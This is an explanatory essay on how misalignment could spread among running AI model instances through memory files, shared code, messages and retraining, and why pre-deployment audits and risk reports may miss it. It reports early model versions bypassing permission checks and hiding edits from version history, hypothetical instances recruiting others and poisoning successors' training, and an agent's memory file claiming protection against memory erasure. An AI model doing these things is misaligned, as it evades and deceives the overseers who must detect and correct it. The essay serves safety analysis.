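# Deployment-time spread of misalignment and how risk reports should address it

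## Risk reports, alignment tests and what running models pass on

Deployment-time spread of misalignment is one way an AI model could become dangerous after its developer has tested and deployed it. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims, or acts in ways, that its developer did not intend and would reject. An instance is a running copy of the model, at work on one task or conversation. In deployment-time spread, a misaligned disposition starts in a few instances and becomes common because instances read the notes, code, summaries and messages that other instances have written.

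The possibility that misalignment spreads during deployment matters most for risk reports, in which developers publicly explain how much danger they think their models pose and why. Their arguments rely heavily on tests run before deployment. These tests measure a model as it starts out, so a developer who assumes the results hold for the whole deployment may need to defend that assumption.

### Risk reports

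When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card, which mostly gives test results. A risk report includes much of the same material but also draws a conclusion about overall risk. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote its first one as practice. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) looked at the models the company had in use in summer 2025 and found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Two reviews came out with it, one internal and one from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

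When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded that model. It published the report on Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, according to the version history of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks (Anthropic, 2026). Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy made the reports periodic.

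Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, requires a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers every model the company has released to the public and any internal model it judges significantly riskier than anything in an earlier report. Internal models that do large-scale, fully autonomous research are included automatically. Between reports, Anthropic must produce a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of concluding that an internal model poses significantly greater risk. Each report has to give the evidence on capabilities and behaviour, describe the mitigations and how well they work, estimate the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic also undertakes to keep its practices in line with the mitigations it has described or to report the change, but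 this commitment doesn't cover whether the model's own dispositions stay as described.

Risk reports still get little outside checking. The policy requires a full external review only when a report covers models past a high threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information, or when the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. METR reviewed the misalignment part of the August 2026 report, working only from the internal version. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes this review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Someone judging a risk report should expect to rely mostly on the developer's own account of the evidence.

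Other companies publish less complete arguments. In May 2026, Alex Mallen, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, compared several companies' documents in *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*. He found that Meta's report on its Muse Spark model included an overall assessment of loss-of-control risk. He found no substantive analysis of that risk in the documents for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1, xAI's Grok 4.1 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although OpenAI supplied more of the relevant evidence.

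### Would it try, and would it succeed?

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (7 April 2026) follows the usual argument of a risk report. It covers Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, and starts from the threat that a model with wide access inside a powerful organisation could tamper with systems or decisions there, making a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic divides this threat into six risk pathways, named routes from a model's action to serious harm. They include deliberately poor work on safety research, backdoors in code, poisoned training data for future models, and a "rogue internal deployment", in which the model runs on the company's machines without authorisation.

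For harm to come about by any of these routes, the model has to attempt the action and the attempt has to succeed. Written as a formula:

risk = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt)

The first factor depends on the model's alignment. Anthropic estimated it from tests, monitoring of the training process, experience with earlier models and trial use inside the company, and concluded with "moderate confidence" that Mythos Preview would not attempt any of the six. The second factor depends on monitoring and security. The main defence was an automated pipeline that scans most of the model's agentic work (work in which it takes actions with tools) after the fact and sends the most suspicious cases to researchers. Code review and restricted computing environments added further obstacles.

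One example is deliberately poor work on safety research, known as sandbagging. Anthropic argued that sabotage frequent enough to matter would probably have shown up in testing or trial use, and that its researchers check the model's work anyway because the model makes honest mistakes. It graded both considerations "moderate" but monitoring only "weak", because a deliberate error can look just like an innocent one and need not leave any trace in the model's written reasoning.

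In its summary, Anthropic rates no mitigating factor above "moderate" for any of the six pathways. Its conclusion that the risk is "very low", though higher than for previous models, therefore depends on several moderate defences working in combination. One of them, the model's likely lack of any propensity to pursue these pathways, is cited for all six, so a change in the model's dispositions during use would weaken all the arguments.

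Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has the same structure, dividing the misalignment case into eight claims. Claims 2 to 4 concern the misalignment that models have or might have, and claims 5 and 6 concern whether safeguards would prevent it from leading to catastrophe.

### What the tests consist of

An alignment assessment is the set of tests and audits a developer runs on a model's behaviour before deploying it. Much of the assessment of Mythos Preview was automated, with a second AI model, the investigator, running it through many scenarios. In the newest set-ups, the investigator could also give the model under test real tools on isolated computers, and sometimes copies of Anthropic's own codebases. The audits tested for hidden goals, deceptive reasoning, willingness to undermine safeguards and attempts to conceal dangerous abilities. Researchers also spent tens of hours reading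 transcripts, choosing some at random so that they did not rely entirely on what an AI grader had flagged.

A known weakness of such tests is that the model may recognise them and behave differently. When Anthropic's researchers tried suppressing the internal signals associated with that recognition, cooperation with harmful instructions rose modestly, while deception and power-seeking changed little. Anthropic's main reassurance came from records of real work during the internal trial, where there was no test to recognise. But ordinary work is less varied and less adversarial than a designed test, so behaviour that only appears in unusual circumstances may never come up.

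The trial was useful because the most concerning behaviour in the early stages appeared during complex internal use, not in the evaluation suite. Early versions of the model sometimes took reckless measures to get past an obstacle, and in rare cases seemed to hide that they had done so. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not known the level of risk when it first deployed the model internally.

Internal deployment means use of a model inside the company that built it, often with wide access and before public release. Anthropic identifies it in its policy as the most likely near-term setting for high-stakes misalignment, because a model used this way has the opportunity to manipulate its successors' training and the evidence about their safety. Mythos Preview worked on research, model training, security and safeguards, often as an autonomous agent. It could not manage access controls, but it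 had the opportunity to take most of the actions in the six pathways. Few outsiders had access to the model, and Anthropic omitted pathways through external use from the April report.

### How a model with fixed weights can change

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that turn input into output. The weights ordinarily stay fixed during use, but the same weights can produce quite different behaviour in different contexts, because an instance produces its next output from both its weights and its context. The context is the text in front of the instance at that moment, including instructions, files, results from tools and its own earlier output.

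Suppose an instance is repairing software overnight and finds a way around a permission check that keeps blocking it. By morning its context has grown too long, so the software around the model replaces the context with a summary and the work continues from there. This step is called compaction, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has a feature for it. If the summary lists the workaround among the methods that worked, the workaround now appears in the instance's context as an established method, without the circumstances that might have made it look doubtful. If that line is also copied into a memory file, other instances start their work with it too, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

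To test its alignment audit on a related case, Anthropic trained a model organism, meaning a model given a deliberate fault to test detection methods. The model inserted bugs into code only after it had worked across several contexts with the same memory file. The audit failed to detect the fault, although earlier exercises of this kind had succeeded. Monitoring of models in use did catch the harmful behaviour, and Anthropic noted that its internal use at the time would not have triggered the fault, although a new tool might. The test shows that an audit can pass a model whose bad behaviour depends on accumulated memory, but a single deliberate fault doesn't show how often training produces one by accident.

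### Coherent and context-dependent misalignment

Misalignment is coherent when it is at work in most of what a model does. In Anthropic's definition, the model is well described as a single, broadly consistent misaligned agent, which may still behave impeccably for long stretches. A bookkeeper who means to defraud an employer is like this. Most of the accounts are correct, but keeping them correct is part of how the bookkeeper earns the trust that the fraud will need. (In the August report the corresponding term is "pervasive".)

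Context-dependent misalignment appears only on some inputs, which may be very rare. It is like a careful driver who becomes reckless when late for a flight. An examiner could ride along for a month and see nothing wrong, even if the driver wasn't faking good behavior.

Anthropic treats the two as ends of a spectrum and offers a heuristic measure of where a model lies on it: the fraction of all possible inputs that elicit misaligned computation. This ranges from most or all inputs to a single prompt that has the effect only occasionally. Nobody can calculate the fraction, because that would require being able to read everything a model computes internally. Anthropic notes that even then it might be unclear what should count as misaligned.

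The company considers coherent misalignment more severe for several reasons. A model that is misaligned on most inputs is more likely to be misaligned when it gets a good opportunity to cause harm. It can also combine many small actions, or prepare something in one context and finish it in another. If it stayed misaligned throughout training, training probably favoured versions that hid the misalignment. Finally, a model that is only rarely misaligned can still help supervise other instances, provided that they don't fail at the same time.

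An audit is more likely to detect misalignment that appears on many inputs. Anthropic therefore relies on auditing mainly to catch coherent misalignment, and gives more weight to trial use and monitoring for narrow, context-dependent cases.

Spread complicates this division of labour. With fixed weights, the fraction in Anthropic's measure cannot change during a deployment, but the inputs that instances actually receive can. Let m(x) be the probability that input x elicits misaligned computation, and p(x, t) the share of the model's work at time t that consists of input x. The misaligned share of the work is then

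M(t) = Σ p(x, t) · m(x), summed over all inputs x

Training fixes m, but p shifts as instances write into the files and messages that other instances read. A model near the context-dependent end of the spectrum could therefore pass its audit without deception and later be misaligned for much of its working time, because the triggering text had spread to most contexts. Anthropic acknowledges a similar possibility, saying that context-dependent misalignment could coordinate across contexts if the behaviour, once elicited, gained significant control over future inputs. This would also undermine the hope that instances fail independently, since they would be reading the same text.

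### Where the idea came from

Mallen first set out the concern in May 2025, in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*. He defined memetic spread as the process by which a disposition that is rare at first becomes more common or more potent through long-term memory. "Memetic" refers to memes in the older sense of ideas that pass from mind to mind. By long-term memory he meant any mechanism for writing information that persists across many tasks and reading it back later. Examples include a store of text or of a model's internal activations, a shared codebase, and a company's chat workspace. Periodic retraining on recent events also counts, though unlike the others it changes the model's weights.

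His example was a model that, in some contexts, comes to dislike how its developer treats the welfare of AI systems. It usually does nothing of consequence about this, but occasionally it leaves a prominent note in a memory bank that humans cannot read, which makes later instances more likely to share the concern. Over time, the concern might grow strong enough to motivate instances to secretly poison the training data of future models.

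Mallen credited earlier writers, especially Seth Herd, who had argued that memory would alter the alignment of AI agents. He also called the risk speculative, since there were no clear, concrete examples yet and he could not say in what medium the values would spread. To his knowledge, no frontier company had mentioned anything like this risk in its safety policy or research.

A year later he returned to the subject in the Redwood Research post on risk reports, this time covering routes that need no special memory system, such as shared code and the open internet. He argues that a model that starts with largely benign motivations can develop widespread dangerous ones during deployment, and that this is the most plausible near-term route to "consistent adversarial misalignment", the hostile form of coherent misalignment. He therefore thinks developers and evaluators, who have commonly relied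 on assessments from before deployment, should make it a substantive part of their risk analysis and planning. He thought the outcome was still quite unlikely with the models of May 2026, because they were unreliable and poor at stealth and long-term planning.

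## Why misalignment can be rare in testing and common in use

A developer tests a model in thousands or perhaps hundreds of thousands of sessions, then deploys it in millions, many of them longer and more open-ended than any test. A behavior that occurs once in a million sessions will probably never appear in testing and will probably appear several times in deployment. That would usually be a small problem, but it becomes a large one if the few affected instances can spread the behavior to others.

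### The argument in steps

Mallen goes through the argument quickly in his Redwood Research post on risk reports. In order, the steps are these:

1. During deployment, an instance meets a situation that testing seldom or never included, such as an unusually ambitious real-world task.
2. In that situation it adopts a misaligned goal, although the model's motivations were largely benign until then.
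3. The goal is a long-term one, which gives the instance a reason to pass it on, since the goal is more likely to succeed with more instances working towards it.
4. Other instances adopt the goal and pass it on in turn, until it is at work across much of the deployment.

Mallen thinks tests could miss the trigger through bad luck, but also because some strategies make sense only in the real world, where an instance might obtain more computing power, win people over or start an unauthorised copy of itself. A simulated task offers few such opportunities, so an instance might not consider these strategies until it was clearly working on a real task.

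It is less obvious why a largely benign model would adopt a dangerous goal halfway through its work. Mallen answers this more fully in Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, where he argues that modest misaligned motivations can drift into ambitious ones. He uses "fitness-seeking" for motivations that centre on performing well in training and evaluation, such as wanting a high reward on the current task, and he thinks the misalignment of current models increasingly looks like this. An instance that cares only about its own score has no reason to seek power over the world, so this kind of misalignment is fairly tame, but he doubts that it would stay so through a long deployment.

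Mallen suggests several ways an instance could come to have an ambitious goal during deployment. Its task might give it a mandate to have large effects on its surroundings. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt found a good deal of misaligned behaviour in Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and Mallen thinks this was probably because Greenblatt was giving them very difficult tasks of large scope. An instance that has covered up a mistake may also need to hide the cover-up, and so has more and more to lose from discovery. Or a model that training has taught to seek reward might realise that nobody is scoring its work any more. What it would do then is unclear, possibly even to the model, and if it reflects on what to pursue instead, the result is hard to predict. Finally, the ambitious goal might arise by chance, and Mallen argues that it may need to arise only once.

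He describes long-term goals as "sticky". An instance with almost any ambitious aim has a reason to recruit more labour to work on it, whereas an instance that wants a good score today gains nothing from recruiting. He therefore thinks long-term goals are somewhat likely to win when the two kinds compete for influence over later instances.

Whether the goal then spreads depends on R, the average number of other instances to which each affected instance passes it. If ten instances start with the goal and R is 0.5, it reaches about 20 instances in all and dies out. If R is 2, the tenth round of transmission alone reaches about 10,000. So even if the trigger is extremely rare, the goal can become common, provided that R stays above 1 for long enough. Nobody has measured R for a dangerous goal in a real deployment, and it would depend on the channels between instances and how readily instances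 adopt what they read.

### Why it may need less capability than deceptive alignment

The more familiar worry is deceptive alignment, in which a model comes out of training with a misaligned goal and behaves well so that its developer will deploy it. This is demanding because the model has to behave well in training and in audits, including audits built to look like real work. It also has to keep the goal out of any reasoning that people read, and keep training from removing it. Later it has to recognise a real opportunity and act. A slip in any of several thousand audit sessions could expose the model. Mallen sees a key bottleneck in having to reliably avoid notice in evaluations while still acting on the goal in deployment.

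In his own scenario, the model passes its audit without deception because there is little or no misalignment to find at that stage, so he thinks spread could become dangerous at a lower level of capability. He adds that, without better defences, the risk from spread may even exceed the risk of the same kind of misalignment arising in training.

Because of this difference, evidence against deceptive alignment may not be evidence against spread. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview estimates from the model's internal activity that, in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural suite, the model privately considered whether it was being tested. That matters a good deal for deceptive alignment, but even a figure of zero would not help rule out spread. A perfect method of reading the model's goals would not help either if the developer applied it only before a misaligned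 goal had formed.

Deliberate spread faces obstacles, though. An instance that tries to pass on a goal has to escape the monitoring of live use, and early on, the instances around it don't share the goal. If a model were deceptively aligned, all its copies would share the goal from the start. For this reason, Redwood Research expects that using one copy of a model to monitor another would work much better against a goal that arises in only a few instances than against deceptive alignment. Unintentional spread, in which an instance continues a pattern it encounters, needs no planning or stealth, but it is also less likely to pass on a worked-out plan.

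### What 2,300 audit sessions can rule out

Anthropic's main automated audit of Mythos Preview consisted of about 2,300 sessions. Anthropic wrote roughly 1,150 scenario descriptions, and two investigator models pursued each one. A judge model then scored the behaviour on several dozen dimensions. Anthropic published average scores but no count of failures, so the calculation here assumes the best case, in which a particular kind of failure never appeared.

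If the failure occurs in a fraction q of sessions, and the sessions are independent, the chance of seeing none in n sessions is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on q is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives q ≈ 3/n when n is large

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. With n = 2,300, the bound is about 0.13%. In a hypothetical deployment of 10 million sessions, a failure rate at that bound would mean about 13,000 failures.

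The same arithmetic shows how likely the audit is to meet a trigger of a given rarity:

| Frequency of the trigger | Chance of at least one in 2,300 sessions | Expected number in 10 million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 21% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.3% | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.23% | 10 |

For a 95% chance of meeting a one-in-a-million trigger, the audit would need about 3 million sessions.

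These numbers are rough, mainly because Anthropic designs its audit sessions to provoke failure instead of drawing them at random from ordinary use. If well designed, such an audit can give a much tighter bound than its size suggests. If a trigger is k times as common in the audit as in ordinary work, the bound for ordinary work falls to 3/(kn). With k = 100, the 13,000 possible failures become 130.

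However, k is unknown and differs between triggers. It may be very large for a situation that the auditors thought of, such as a chance to blackmail someone. But if they didn't think of a situation or couldn't simulate it, k may be zero, and a clean audit then gives no bound. Mallen's triggers are mostly of this second kind: very ambitious tasks, real resources, and long chains of earlier work.

Smaller corrections could raise or lower the bound. Two investigators working from the same description don't provide two fully independent samples, and if the second added nothing, n would be 1,150 and the bound would double. But an investigator can rewind and restart, so one session may contain dozens of conversations. The calculation also assumes that the judge recognises a failure when one occurs.

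Besides the audit, Anthropic also generated tens or hundreds of thousands of transcripts in targeted evaluations and ran an automated review of several hundred thousand from training. If 300,000 transcripts resembled deployment closely enough to count, a one-in-a-million trigger would have about a 26% chance of appearing among them. That is much higher than 0.23%, but training episodes are generally less like a company's daily work than a good simulation is.

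Even a perfectly random sample would estimate only M(0), the misaligned share of the work at the time of sampling, and that share, M(t), can rise afterwards.

### What testing has missed so far

Failures as rare as those in the last row of the table do occur. In early versions of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's monitoring pipeline found clear cases of the model covering up its own wrongdoing in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts. To find any at that rate, the pipeline presumably had to cover more than a million transcripts. In one cover-up Anthropic describes, a model found a way to edit files it lacked permission to edit, then took steps to keep the changes out of the version history. Attempts to get around restrictions were more common, though still below 0.01% of the outputs monitored. Anthropic found no clear cover-ups in the final version.

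Before deploying the first of these versions on its internal tools, the company set aside 24 hours for a team to run about a dozen assessments in parallel. These included a larger automated audit, attempts to persuade the model to steal its own weights, and a replay of a week of real prompts from internal coding work. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead, but it had missed the behaviour that later emerged in internal use.

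Anthropic gives several reasons why its testing missed the problem. Very long sessions are hard to simulate with its automated auditor, and many of the worst behaviours are so rare that finding them takes a large number of transcripts. A small group of testers can't reproduce the variety of work that a whole company gives a model, but giving more people access defeats the purpose of restricting it. The one-day deadline also encouraged the team to look for blatant failures. A longer test would relieve the time pressure, and better tools may help simulate long sessions. The conflict between restricting access and seeing enough variety is harder to remove, because it comes from testing a model before it is widely used.

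Anthropic has since added scenarios that continue real sessions in which earlier models behaved badly. This makes the audit more realistic, but the company notes that it also biases the results, because a new model that behaved just as badly in different situations would score better. The gap is serious here because the argument about spread concerns situations that nobody has seen yet.

A later model, Claude Mythos 5, also surprised Anthropic. In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, the company writes that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It searched the model's training for the source of some of the biased reasoning involved but could not identify a single root cause. Without a known cause, it's hard to decide which situations the next audit should include.

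All this is good evidence that a model can pass its assessment and still behave badly in rare situations, but it is much weaker evidence about the later steps. After investigating the early versions of Mythos Preview, Anthropic was fairly confident that these versions were trying to complete the user's task by unwanted means and had no unrelated hidden goal. Anthropic also doesn't describe any of them recruiting other instances.

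### Whether selection is weaker in deployment

One objection to Mallen's argument accepts that testing will miss rare failures but denies that the dangerous ones would spread. Reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good results, strengthens whatever scores well over a huge number of rounds. Selection during deployment is looser, and a note or habit persists if instances keep copying it. According to the objection, if reinforcement learning didn't produce a power-seeking model, deployment is unlikely to. The two processes differ, but the properties of a model that make dangerous motivations hard to reach in one probably make them hard to reach in the other.

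Selection for long-term goals also gets very few rounds, because a memory that helps with a six-month project shows its value only after six months. Notes that help immediately go through many rounds in that time and should crowd out the ones that serve long-term goals. And while the weights stay fixed, a note that encourages scheming has to work on a model that training has made averse to it. On this view, developers should expect the first faults to spread to be ones they have already seen in training, such as careless work or gaming of tests.

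The reply is that the goal doesn't have to come from selection. Redwood Research traces it to an ambitious task, reflection or chance, and selection matters only once the goal exists and the AI that has it is trying to preserve it. Deployment also gives an instance more reason to think ahead. In most training episodes, its actions affect nothing after the episode except through the update to its weights. In deployment, the code it writes stays in use and later instances will work on the same project, so long-term reasoning is more natural there even if nothing rewards it.

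The most relevant experiment so far mostly supports the objection. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave one of six AI agents an ideology and the drive to spread it, while the others worked together on a coding project. Another model rewrote the starting instructions over successive generations, guided by scores for how well each version spread. The researchers counted an agent as converted only if its memory file clearly advocated the ideology at the end.

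Even with this deliberate search for contagious wording, harmful ideologies generally spread less well than benign ones. Agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B were susceptible to "AI supremacy", the idea that AI systems should dominate people, but those running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were immune. Spread fell sharply when the first agent could reach the others only through an intermediary. Adding a short warning to an agent's instructions also made that agent almost immune.

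These results suggest that R is low for openly harmful ideas among well-trained models, at least in small groups over 30 turns. The search was also more determined than anything likely to happen by accident. But the experiment supplied the goal, so it didn't test whether one would arise on its own. The agents also spread the goal by open persuasion, and a habit passed on through shared code might meet less resistance because it wouldn't look like an ideology.

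An idea classed as benign may still lead to harm. Papadopoulos and colleagues count both a love of whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems as benign. GPT-5.4 resisted AI supremacy, but one of its memory files from the welfare runs proposed that machines have a right to protection against "arbitrary memory erasure". Mallen's 2025 example of memetic spread began with much the same concern and ended with instances sabotaging their successors' training. The Papadopoulos experiment doesn't show anything like that sabotage, but it suggests that an idea could spread in a form that models accept, and that any danger would depend on what later instances take it to justify.

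The objection is probably right about what would spread first. It is weaker when a developer has worked hard to prevent scheming in training but has done nothing about deployment, because training and deployment then lack the similarity the objection depends on. It would be weaker still if models stored memories in a form that people can't read, or kept learning during deployment.

### Whether the goal would be ambitious

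A rare misaligned goal need not be ambitious, and most recorded misalignment isn't. The early versions of Mythos Preview that searched for credentials were trying to finish a task. Such a goal ends with the task and gives the instance no reason to recruit others. An instance that pursues only its own reward might even report another instance's misbehavior if reporting earned a reward.

Mallen accepts most of this. In the Redwood Research post he lists lack of ambition and selfishness among the properties that make fitness-seekers safer, and he expects developers to notice their misbehaviour at first. But he argues that goals can drift, and that among millions of sessions, one instance might change from a modest goal to an ambitious one.

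The evidence for that change is thin. Models do seem to cheat more on difficult tasks, but cheating on a task is very different from adopting a lasting aim. There is also some evidence against the change, since Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview's character was more stable over long conversations than that of earlier models. That finding concerns drift within a conversation, and a goal could also build up across a series of instances that each inherit the previous one's notes. But a model that stays stable in the first case seems somewhat more likely to stay stable in the second.

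Even if an ambitious goal "need arise only once," it spreads only if the instance that adopts it finds a way to reach others, they go along with it, and nobody notices in time. With invented figures, if each instance that adopts such a goal has a one in a thousand chance of starting a chain that lasts, ten such instances would start at least one lasting chain about 1% of the time. A risk report therefore needs an estimate for every step, as well as for how rarely the goal first arises.

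Unambitious dispositions can also spread without anyone intending it. An instance that learns from a shared file to skip a permission check will skip it whatever its goals. The harm is more limited and easier to notice, and it does not amount to the adversarial misalignment Mallen has in mind. But this behaviour is closer to what developers have already seen, so a report that considered only ambitious goals would omit the more probable case.

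### What internal use can show

Anthropic's best answer to the sampling problem is its internal trial, which provides far more sessions than an audit and includes the memory files and shared code that staff use. If 2 million monitored transcripts contained no case of a certain failure, the 3/n rule would put the rate at no more than about 15 in 10 million sessions, compared with the 13,000 allowed by the audit's bound.

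That bound holds only if monitoring detects the failure and later use resembles the trial. The resemblance may fade as people come to trust the model. Anthropic reports that as Mythos Preview proved reliable, staff used it more broadly, often with more access and less frequent human interaction than they had given earlier models. The company compares the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients on more dangerous climbs. If ambitious tasks trigger the failure, it will become more common as staff trust the model with more of them.

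A trial may also be too short. Anthropic first made an early version available internally on 24 February, about six weeks before the system card of 7 April, and changed the model during that time. Suppose a disposition began in one context and doubled its reach every week. After six weeks it would be in 64 contexts, which monitoring could easily miss among millions of transcripts. After 20 weeks it would be in about a million, unless someone intervened. Real growth may be less regular, but a trial that finds no spread rules out only the kinds that would have become visible before it ended.

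Developers can also cite earlier models, arguing that because previous deployments showed no attempts at spread, a somewhat more capable model in a similar setting probably won't attempt it either. Redwood Research considers this somewhat reasonable if the earlier deployments were representative. Mallen doubts that they will be, because he expects spread to become possible as capability grows. A developer could cite the same clean record with each increase in capability until the deployment in which spread occurs. He also doubts that the record will stay clean, because a version of xAI's Grok has already picked up a persona in public use.

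Mallen thinks misaligned instances could avoid early detection even without an overall plan, because their attempts could cluster where there is a good opportunity, and an instance without one might not try. He makes an exception for instances whose goals are confined to the current task, which can't wait for a better opportunity and may take bigger risks. This kind of misalignment is less dangerous but may give more warning, so a developer shouldn't treat an absence of warnings as equally strong evidence against goals that extend beyond the task.

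The objections reduce the risk, some of them considerably, but each depends on facts about a particular deployment: whether people can read the memory that instances share, how the model responds to what other instances write, and how long the trial lasted and what tasks it covered. A developer who thinks these facts make spread unlikely can state them in the risk report, where a reviewer can check them. If the report doesn't discuss spread, the reviewer has only the pre-deployment results, which the report assumes without saying so will continue to hold.

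## The channels through which it could spread

A channel is any route from one instance's output to another instance's input. Channels limit R, the rate of onward transmission, because an instance can only influence instances that read its output. A developer can count those instances without knowing anything about the model's motives, so listing the channels is a sensible place to start.

### Drawing up the list

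The list of channels has to come from the particular deployment, because the same model can have almost none if it starts every task with an empty folder and many if it works in a company's codebase with a memory file and other agents to communicate with.

A developer can build the list by writing down everything that enters a typical instance's context, including its standing instructions, the files it opens and the results its tools return. For each item, the developer asks whether another instance could have written or changed it. The developer then lists every place where an instance can leave something that outlasts its task, and asks who reads it. If a place on the second list is missing from the first, the developer has probably overlooked a reader.

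People are an easily overlooked channel. An engineer who pastes one instance's diagnosis into another instance's prompt connects the two just as a shared file would. Design documents may also omit some channels, since agents have sometimes communicated through places that nobody intended for that purpose. Records of what instances read and wrote are therefore a better source for identifying channels.

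Deployments of coding and research agents will usually have several of these channels:

| Channel | What it carries | Who reads it | How long it lasts | Who can see it | How to reset it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compaction summary | Conclusions, plans and methods from the old context | The same instance as it continues, sometimes a successor | The rest of the task | Readable, but people seldom look | Restart from the original instructions |
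| Memory file | Notes, preferences, procedures | Every later instance with access | Possibly the whole deployment | Readable if it is text, not if it stores internal activations | Clear it or restore an earlier copy |
| Shared code and documents | Working code, comments, conventions | Instances and staff on the project, and anyone who copies from it | Often years | Open to review, though there may be too much to review closely | Undo the change and trace the copies |
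| Messages between agents | Requests, claims, proposals | The recipients | One session, unless a recipient saves them | Monitors can read them if the developer's own system carries them | End the session and check what recipients saved |
| Open internet | Posts, pages, public code | Anyone, including other companies' models | Indefinitely | Public, but too large to watch | Mostly outside the developer's control |
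| Weight updates | Facts, skills, dispositions | Every instance on the new weights | Until the developer replaces the weights | People can read the training data, but not easily what the model learned from it | Return to earlier weights |

The instance that writes a compaction summary is usually the one that reads it, so the summary does more to prolong a disposition than to spread it. Compaction still counts as a channel because whatever the summary preserves may reach a memory file or a repository hours later.

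A memory file's effect may depend largely on how its text enters the context. OpenClaw, a popular framework for running autonomous agents, inserts a file named SOUL.md into the agent's standing instructions at every start. Text placed there probably influences the agent more than text in a file it has to find and open. Memory is also hard to imitate in a test. Redwood Research points out that a developer could build an artificial memory bank as large as the real one and still not reproduce the long history that determined which notes stayed in it.

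Shared code differs from memory in that people copy it. A flawed function may turn up in projects whose staff have never heard of the original, and a copied pattern may contain no statement that a reader could question. Messages are shorter-lived, but they let a sender that meets resistance argue back and try again.

The open internet is the only channel on the list that routinely crosses between companies, and it seems to be how a version of xAI's Grok picked up a persona while in public use. A web page can end up in a later model's training data, which makes it part of the last channel as well.

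Weight updates reach the most instances at once. If a developer retrained its model every few days on recent events, a note that influenced one update would influence every instance afterwards. But if training instead reinforces the answers that people rate highly, an instance has no ready way to pass specific content to its successors.

### Plans, mistakes and habits

An instance may pass on a deliberate instruction or plan, a mistaken assumption, or a disposition that readers imitate although no instance meant to share it. These call for different monitoring. A monitor can look for a plan, because it has to appear in some form that a reader can act on, although the writer may disguise it. A mistaken assumption looks like any other statement of fact, so a monitor would need to know the facts to catch it. An imitated disposition may not appear in any sentence.

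Redwood Research thinks developers may well prevent most unintentional misuse of memory through routine fixes, because it would show up as undesirable behaviour. Deliberate spread may be harder to stop, since the instance would be trying to get around the fixes.

The best evidence on spread through deliberate messages comes from a second experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues, which they call the virus chain. In each session, two agents exchanged messages, and the software then wiped their contexts, leaving only their files for the next session. The researchers planted an ideology in one agent's SOUL.md and paired that agent with fresh ones. The agents it converted were then paired with another fresh group, and so on for up to ten rounds.

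Some messages, which the researchers had bred to last, survived the whole chain mostly intact. Many others kept spreading but changed. One began as an argument that agents depend on American technology and therefore on American dominance, and in later rounds became a remark about depending on x86 processors and Linux. Some messages stayed intact because they contained an instruction for each reader to copy the text word for word, which should make them easier to find by searching for repeated passages.

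The experiment also gives a condition for growth. If a fraction p of contacts ends with the other agent adopting the idea and passing it on, the idea spreads when each agent has more than 1/p contacts. At p = 5%, that means more than 20 contacts. An agent sending private messages may never reach that many, but a file that 1,000 instances open would be enough even at p = 0.2%. This is why the table's column for readers should give actual numbers. In the same researchers' experiments with coding agents, however, p was close to zero for openly harmful ideas and well-trained models.

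A mistaken assumption can grow stronger as it passes from one agent to the next. In *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (2026), agents considered a scenario in turn, each seeing the previous agents' reasoning. A single, apparently objective sentence gave the first agent a slight bias. Later agents treated that bias as confirmed and strengthened it.

Agents also tend to side with a majority. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports an experiment in which three models saw the opinions of other AI assistants and then chose a position. All three followed the majority under all five wordings of the prompt, though the wording could affect which opinions a group might lock into. If several instances have copied an assumption from the same file, the next reader may mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. Both experiments concern opinions and biases,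 so they don't show how often agents would accept a false claim about their own work, which they can often check.

### Habits that pass through training

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from one model to another through training data that seems unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated it in 2025, using a design that *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and repeats. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains more than numbers and train a "student", a copy of the same model, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student is more likely to name cats than it was before training.

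Later experiments used behaviour that would matter more in an agent. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher to prefer deleting files and accounts, then had it do 400 safe tasks such as listing directories. They removed every record that matched any of 25 patterns related to deletion and trained students on the rest. On ambiguous tasks, where archiving would have been as reasonable as deleting, the students' first action was destructive 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The students' rate varied widely between training runs, from 8.8% to 59.8%.

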